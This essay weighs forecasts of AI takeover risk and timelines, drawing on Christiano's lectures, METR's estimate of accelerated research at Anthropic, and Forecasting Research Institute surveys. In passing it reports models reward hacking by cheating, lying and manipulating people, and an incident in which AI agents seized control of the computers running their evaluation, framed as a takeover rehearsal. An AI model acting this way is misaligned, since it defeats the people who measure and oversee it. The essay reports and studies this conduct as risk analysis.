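In November 2026, Paul Christiano began three public lectures by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible, and led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he spoke only for himself in the lectures.

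He warned the audience that nobody has a quantitative model that could produce the probability of a takeover, or a set of similar past events to compare it with. Any number is somebody's opinion, and he could imagine people saying 10%, 50% or 90%. His own estimates come from the lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin published, and from an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz quotes at length:

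| Event | Christiano's estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About one in three | Developers don't slow down |
| Loss of control within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None; allows for a slowdown |
| Loss of control within a year | "Significantly more" than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| Takeover, with no deadline | About 50% | The world builds AI as quickly and easily as it can |
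| Takeover, with no deadline | "Exceptionally high" | Realistic policy responses |

Christiano said only "risk" when he gave the one-year figures, without specifying what kind. Mowshowitz takes him to mean loss of control, which fits the rest of what Christiano said. The phrase "nearer 10% than 1%" is also imprecise, since it could describe anything above about 5%.

He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is close to what Scott Alexander calls the point of no return, which comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s in Alexander's most likely scenario. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that something similar happens about a decade earlier if nobody slows down.

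### Do these figures fit together?

At full speed, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and roughly even odds of a takeover at some point. Multiplying them gives:

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

This fits his "significantly more" than 10% for one year at full speed, though only roughly, because the 50% has no deadline. Even if superintelligence arrived within the year, some takeovers would come after the year ended, which would lower the one-year figure. But such a sudden arrival would probably be more dangerous than a later one, which would raise the figure. If the chance of takeover were 70% for an arrival within a year and 40% for a later one, the overall figure would still be 50%, and the one-year figure could be as high as 23%.

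In the 17% version, a third of the total risk on the fastest path falls in the first year and the rest comes later, which agrees with Christiano's remark that much of the risk is more than 12 months away.

Christiano's figure of around 10% makes sense as an average over what developers might do. For example, if they are equally likely to continue at full speed, with a 17% risk, or slow down, with a 3% risk, the average is 10%. Christiano hasn't published a breakdown like this, and other combinations would give the same average.

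Christiano's 50% estimate of takeover risk assumes that the world builds AI as fast as it can. He doesn't expect that to happen, and he hopes the real probability is much lower. People who repeat the figure tend to loosen this condition. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on his podcast, described it as the risk if people don't take significant additional precautions. Companies already take some precautions, so Wiblin's wording could describe them carrying on as they are instead of moving as fast as possible.

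Christiano gave no number for the risk with realistic policy, but he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Suppose that cancer is the most common other cause and would kill a quarter of them in a world without dangerous AI. The chance of dying because of AI would then have to exceed 20%, rather than 25%, because AI would kill some of the people who would otherwise die of cancer. Christiano thinks that some people might survive a takeover. If half of them did, and no other kind of AI accident killed anyone, the chance of a takeover would have to exceed 40%. That is a lot to infer from one remark in a lecture, but it suggests that his overall estimate may not be far below 50%.

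### From automated research to takeover

Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research, which he thinks could squeeze ten years of progress into one through recursive self-improvement. He answers the common objection that extra labour should help less and less, because discoveries get harder and chips are scarce, by citing METR's account that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace despite those limits. He was also impressed by how well AI had recently done on research problems in mathematics and computer science. He says his most obvious forecasting mistake has been to expect slower progress than occurred.

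Faster progress would be less worrying if developers could trust their models' aims. Christiano thinks current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and he doesn't think developers can yet rely on any proposed fix.

Christiano's main example is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents ended up in control of the computers running their evaluation. He sees almost every stage of a takeover attempt in it. The agents didn't come to see people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over anything larger, but he argues that people might struggle to recover from a similar incident involving far more capable models.

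Mowshowitz suspects that many people who disagree with Christiano reject this last step, and he describes several ways such an incident could end much better. An AI might stop seeking further control once it had its reward, or it might decide that the consequences or risks of going further were too great. People might also notice the problem while they could still fix it easily.

Christiano then explains why slowing down wouldn't remove the danger. He thinks that if a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance the model would leak, or someone would steal it or the techniques used to build it. The company would then have a competitor with the same system and possibly less interest in safety. Mowshowitz agrees that theft is a serious problem, and doubts that anyone could protect a model from a foreign state once it was running in data centres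 around the world. He thinks a company would have a better chance of protecting a model it used only internally. He is much less worried that rivals would catch up by their own efforts if the leading American companies paused.

Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessments, or the bodies that govern AI, are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond in time. If research is partly automated and AI improves greatly within months, an annual review or slow legislation would come too late.

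Automated research and reward-seeking models account for most of the danger if AI development proceeds at full speed. Weak security and slow institutions explain why Christiano still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic policy. The evidence for these four factors varies a lot. METR has tried to measure the speed of research, and developers have documented many cases of cheating by current models. But nobody has seen a company try to contain a superintelligence, so we have to guess how well the company's security would work or how quickly a government would react. Someone could accept all of Christiano's claims about speed and still estimate a much lower risk because they trust institutions more.

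### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

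Anthropic combines benchmark results into an index and tracks how quickly new models raise it. Since October 2025, the index has risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). "Twice as fast" means that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, not that the models are twice as capable.

Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by the public models alone, progress could have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. METR could also see scores for unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and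 adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up. Its staff think Anthropic's use of AI probably accounts for most of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, an estimate METR called very uncertain. People at Anthropic told METR that AI still contributes mostly by assisting human researchers rather than by working alone.

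In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and faster employees don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

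Ryan Greenblatt had similar doubts in April, when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain. Taken literally, he writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the models were that useful. Even if they were, researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, so a fourfold gain in labour would speed up progress by much less than four times.

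For the same reason, doubling overall progress would take far more than doubling each employee's productivity, unless something other than labour also improved.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Five days after METR published its estimates, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used them in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They first calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Treating AI as responsible for 80% of a doubling on a ratio scale gives the same answer, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, the group's own scenario.

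All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only even odds of one arriving before 2029. The forecasters define such a researcher roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

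The group compared several ways of estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
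| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model in which better software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it allows for automation speeding up later progress. It gives a later date if the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026. The group wrote quickly because it considered the matter urgent. It says some of the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would overturn its main conclusions.

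The six methods agree to within about 18 months, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because several of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. An error in those sources would shift several of the dates together. The methods also all assume that recent trends will continue until AI can do all of the research. If the last part of research is much harder to automate than the rest, all the extrapolations will be too early.

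These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so they don't imply any particular total risk. The group warns that companies aren't on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. But its members can still disagree about the risk when they assume the same arrival period. In the 2022 thread, Kokotajlo's estimate was much higher than Lifland's.

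The Project and Christiano have fairly similar views on timing. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and the Project gives a 35–65% chance that, within a slightly longer period, AI will beat top experts at virtually every task. Christiano's number is lower partly because he sets a higher standard, which is AI that people would have little hope of controlling.

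### Mowshowitz and Shlegeris

Mowshowitz agrees that people should expect AI sooner than they used to, but he worries that some are starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal forecast. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

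He still considers it unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, which makes sense because more has to happen first. He gives no breakdown, but if there were a 45% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, a 50% chance that it leads to a much stronger AI within the same year, and a 50% chance that people then lose the ability to change course before the year ends, the chance of passing the point of no return in 2027 would be about 11%.

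He also points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates considerably. Suppose that AI needs another three years of progress at the old pace before it can automate research. It would reach that point in early 2029 at 1.3 times the old pace (near the bottom of METR's range), in about May 2028 at twice the old pace, and in November 2027 at three times. If progress continues to accelerate, all three dates will be earlier.

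In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His estimate could be quite close to Christiano's figure of around 10% for the next year alone if the risk is concentrated in the next few years. Three years at 10% a year would add up to 27%, leaving only 8 points for the other seven. If the risk were constant, it would be 4.2% a year, less than half of Christiano's figure.

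Shlegeris says he mostly agrees with Greenblatt about how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, on average, and would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Combined with the 35% chance of a takeover in the next ten years, this gives about a 9% chance that a takeover happens in that time and eventually leads to extinction. Greenblatt imagined most of the deaths coming within a few years, but said full extinction might take considerably longer.

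### How much does a doubled pace prove?

Sceptics can draw much of their reply from METR's own report. Anthropic's index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI improves especially quickly at these because developers can train it on them. Deciding which research question is worth a month of work is harder to score. METR is even less certain how much progress has sped up on vaguer tasks like this, though it notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

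Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a more typical pace would have been 50% faster, the speed-up on the index falls from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

A one-time improvement can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers began releasing these in 2024, so their invention can't by itself explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. But METR says that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal when that acceleration began.

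METR also estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need, and this measure looked less dramatic early in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was only slightly above the trend for tasks it completed half the time, and on or slightly below the trend for tasks it completed 80% of the time. He estimated that Mythos could complete tasks of around 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours. By November Todd was more bullish. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude could be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

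The share of the speed-up that METR credits to AI matters as much as the speed-up itself, because only AI's contribution feeds back into faster AI research. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's contribution is a speed-up of only about 1.23 times. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so a result this small would not have surprised him. In August, Greenblatt told Patel that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031.

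In their interview, Patel and Christiano discuss why Anthropic's revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled in pace. The slowdown is weak evidence against METR's estimate, because some of the best evidence for the acceleration came from models that Anthropic hasn't released and customers can't yet pay for. It would be stronger evidence if growth were still slowing a year after those models' release.

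METR saw no sign that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about these limits several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

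Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives one reason not to rely on Anthropic's public statements. In August the company said that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In its private report, it put the central estimate of the speed-up just below twofold and admitted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from a leading indicator in the private report. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

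In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers move faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions, but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is helping. The secrecy is a reason to keep a wide range of estimates, including ones above METR's central figure. It doesn't particularly support the sceptics' case, since Anthropic may have redacted the best evidence for acceleration.

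Knowing precisely how much AI speeds up research wouldn't be enough to determine the risk of takeover. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal while the models doing the work pose little risk of catastrophe.

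Prakash Narayanan also accepts the speed, but he told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that he doesn't believe self-improvement is "that powerful". Faster progress on Anthropic's index doesn't answer his objection that an AI would still need physical resources.

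## Do researchers disagree about the risk or about the date?

They disagree about both, though any two of them may disagree about only one. Christiano and Prakash Narayanan both think AI may soon be improving itself, for example, but they are about as far apart on the risk as two people can be. The table places some prominent views, with the dates when their holders stated them:

| | Lower total risk | Higher total risk |
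|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI probably soon | Scott Alexander (June 2026); Prakash Narayanan (November 2026) | Paul Christiano (November 2026) |
| Powerful AI later, or at no stated date | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (April 2025) | Steven Byrnes (June 2025); Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (September 2025) |

Alexander thinks AI will probably help solve alignment before it can overpower people. Prakash Narayanan expects competition and physical limits to stop any one system from taking control. Christiano thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year and doubts that companies or governments are ready to contain it.

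### Slow adoption and ordinary controls

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who puts the risk at zero) and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods may appear quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and workers and institutions then have to change how they operate. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

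This argument is about dates and doesn't by itself show that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor's low estimate of the danger depends more on their distinction between intelligence and power. They argue that AI gets power mostly when people grant it, and that companies have commercial and legal reasons to audit, monitor and restrict their systems. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they don't offer a p(doom).

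The research speed-up that METR found at Anthropic casts some doubt on the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about dates. A company that uses AI for its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it, so it could build a superintelligence while most offices were still getting used to much weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that people will keep control, but people would be applying audits and limits to a system nobody had experience with, without the decades of gradual adjustment that make the essay reassuring.

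### High risk without a short timeline

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. In his essay *Foom & Doom*, he expects it to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He thinks such an algorithm could run on modest hardware and might need very little further research to go from unimpressive to superintelligent. He expects the resulting superintelligence to have no real concern for people unless somebody makes a technical breakthrough in alignment first.

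Nobody has invented this algorithm yet, so the argument doesn't fix a date. AGI could still arrive soon if language models stall, even though their success is the main reason so many people expect it soon. Computing power has become much cheaper. A training run with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, so many small groups can afford to try new ideas. That makes a discovery within ten years plausible, though hardly certain.

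Byrnes and Christiano therefore both see a high risk but would watch for different warnings. If AI speeds up research at Anthropic, Christiano's dates move closer. Byrnes has less reason to change his, though better AI assistants might help someone find the missing algorithm sooner. His expectation that language models will fall short has become harder to defend since he wrote the essay, but the danger he describes doesn't depend on it, because a superintelligence with no concern for people would be just as dangerous if it grew out of a language model.

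Yudkowsky and Soares consider the risk high but decline to give a date. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They reason that developers grow an AI through training instead of designing its aims, so they can't give it the aims they intend, and they would not get a second try after a failure. The book compares its forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which is possible without knowing where each molecule will be a minute later.

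Yudkowsky and Soares put existential risk near certainty if superintelligence is built. Total risk also depends on whether anyone builds it, and they campaign for an international ban. Two readers whom their book convinces completely can therefore report different total risks because they disagree about politics. One who thinks a ban has a 40% chance of holding forever should report a p(doom) from superintelligence of about 60%, while one who thinks a ban is hopeless should report nearly 100%.

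### The 2022 tournament

Each of these authors answered a different question, which weakens the comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried several times to put the same questions to people who disagree. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who worked in teams and had incentives to persuade each other. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as "extinction".

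| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The gap between domain experts and superforecasters was smaller for all causes together. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median estimates as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' as 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction.

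The groups also disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. They forecast when a single system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Institute, the median superforecaster expected this in 2060 and the median expert in 2046.

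Fourteen years sounds like a lot, but it explains little of the disagreement about extinction by 2100. In another question, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100, and the five AI experts who answered gave 87%. If we assume that only AGI could cause extinction, we can divide each group's extinction risk by its chance of arrival:

AI experts: 3% ÷ 0.87 ≈ 3.4%

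Superforecasters: 0.38% ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.5%

The experts' estimate was eight times the superforecasters' before this adjustment and is still about seven times theirs after it. A later arrival also leaves less time before 2100 for something to go wrong, which the adjustment does not account for.

A survey after the tournament came closer to testing this directly. It told participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. These are the medians for those who answered:

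| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 because of AI, no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

The gap narrows only a little when forecasters assume the same deadline for AGI. It narrows much more when the forecast period is extended by a century, so much of the disagreement seems to be about how long disaster takes to follow AGI. The comparison is rough because the last two rows count extinction from any cause, and some of the superforecasters' extra risk after 2100 may not come from AI.

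Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither side had changed the other's views much. They also found that people with strong concerns about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because nobody would check their forecasts for 2100 and embarrass them if they were wrong.

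Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

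Across all the resolved questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use these results to decide whose p(doom) to believe. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to prefer their dates, but it is weaker evidence about what powerful AI will do once it exists.

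### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The tournament may have spread people's attention over too many questions, so in April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* how they chose 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants.

In the tournament, the sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Because the organisers picked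 people who disagreed strongly, we can't infer from these groups what superforecasters or AI experts in general believe.

Participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. These were their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
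|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

A gap of about 20 percentage points remained, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which had just come out.

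The groups also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. The best of about 250 ideas was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. If the groups disagreed mainly because they had different expectations for the 2020s, some question of this kind should have removed much more.

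The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a few billion people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count. One participant later complained that readers routinely misinterpret the study because the question was about literal extinction. This is slightly overstated, since collapse also counted, but the point is fair. The same participant had a p(doom) of 20–30% but put the probability of literal extinction below 5%.

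The definition also affected the concerned group's numbers. Its most worried member lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone, or at least not immediately, and gave such a takeover a 10% probability. Most definitions of existential catastrophe include takeovers with and without extinction, so the lower number is not a sign of growing optimism.

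### How much of the gap is about timing?

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, in each case because of AI. (In the median country, people rated their lives at about 5.7.) The groups were suddenly much closer:

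| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The study subtracts the last row from 100% to get its headline figures of 40% and 30%. Adding up the sceptics' figures for the separate periods gives almost 40% instead of 30%, because the medians for different questions don't have to sum to 100%.

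It is tempting to conclude that the two groups agree about total risk and disagree only about the date. But the question changed in two ways at once. The comparison went from existential catastrophe to a wider range of harms, and from 2100 to 3023. The first row of the table lets us separate these changes, since it has the wider outcomes and the earlier deadline:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference | Ratio |
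|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points | 167 |
| Wider harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 points | 4.6 |
| Wider harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 1.3 |

The wider definition accounts for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' estimates. Even for the period up to 2100, it cuts the concerned group's estimate from 167 times the sceptics' to less than five times. In percentage points, the wider definition makes the disagreement larger, and only the longer period shrinks it. Both descriptions are correct, but ratios seem more useful for judging how differently the groups see the world, and percentage points for judging how differently they might want to act.

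The two groups do disagree about timing. Their values of R for the wider harms are fairly similar, but the concerned group places almost nine tenths of its risk before 2100, compared with about a quarter for the sceptics. The sceptics also expect a dangerous period that eventually ends, so their view looks like the concerned group's with the danger moved back by about a century. Their figures work out at a risk of about 0.1 percentage points a year until 2100, slightly more in the following century and less than a quarter as much after that.

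However, the groups were thinking about different disasters. The median concerned participant put 12% on powerful AI intentionally causing extinction before 2100 and another 3% on AI causing it by accident. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from futures in which people survive but are miserable. The largest part was a 4% chance that people would use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state, which was twice the concerned group's figure. Such a state might fall after a decade, so a 30% chance of at least one of these harms is not a 30% total risk of existential catastrophe. The study did not include a thousand-year forecast for existential catastrophe alone.

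The sceptics' dates also depend on which event they are forecasting. Both groups thought it likely that AI that beats people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas would exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

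The sceptics thought this could take another 350 years partly because they expected some important tasks to keep needing people, as has happened with driving, and robots to improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely. The Forecasting Research Institute considers its explanation of the gap preliminary. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", so their disagreement wasn't about timing. Some participants also didn't think it would necessarily be bad for AI to replace humans as the dominant force.

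The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced AI would be very likely to develop goals that made killing people useful or acceptable. Sceptics replied that the range of possible goals is huge and few of them require anyone's death. One sceptic, with the alias Gus, put the chance that a sentient superintelligence would seek human extinction at 15%, and suspected a few other sceptics would find that high. This dispute is about how dangerous superintelligence would be, whenever it arrived.

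### What forecasters expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now polls a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

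The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The median year of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. With a 20% chance that it doesn't, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

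In 2022 the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. By 2026 it was three years earlier than the experts'. The definitions and most of the people had changed, but the disagreement about arrival seems to have largely disappeared. Superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. If different dates had been the main reason the two groups' risk estimates differed, those estimates should have converged too.

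To test that, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same people to estimate the risk under several assumptions about AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its questions about the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, with separate forecasts for different speeds of progress. Two people who give different overall risks but the same risk in each scenario disagree only about how fast AI will progress. These questions are more useful than asking only for an overall p(doom), although they cover deaths rather than loss of control.

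The panel's dates are much later than those in the AI Futures Project's forecast or Christiano's lectures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had already found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The dates differ partly because the milestones are defined differently. AI could automate research at one company years before a commercial product outperforms good professionals in every office job at an acceptable price and a majority of the panel agrees that it does.

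But the panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, while the survey was still open. The panel also answered several months before METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. I would give the panel's dates less weight than those of forecasters who had seen that evidence, and would not treat 2050 as the current view of experts.

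Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A list of medians does not show that uncertainty. Experts whose median dates are 2040 and 2060 may both think 2050 is quite likely.

### When the wording changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers show that much of an apparent disagreement can come from how the question is framed. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

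A machine that can do every task can do every job, so researchers' estimated dates for the two should be almost the same. But a journalist who had seen only one of the two questions could report that AI researchers expect full automation within 25 years or not for nearly a century, depending on which question it was.

The risk questions had a similar problem. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. The groups were made up of different people, but with samples this large, chance is an unlikely explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger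 easier to imagine.

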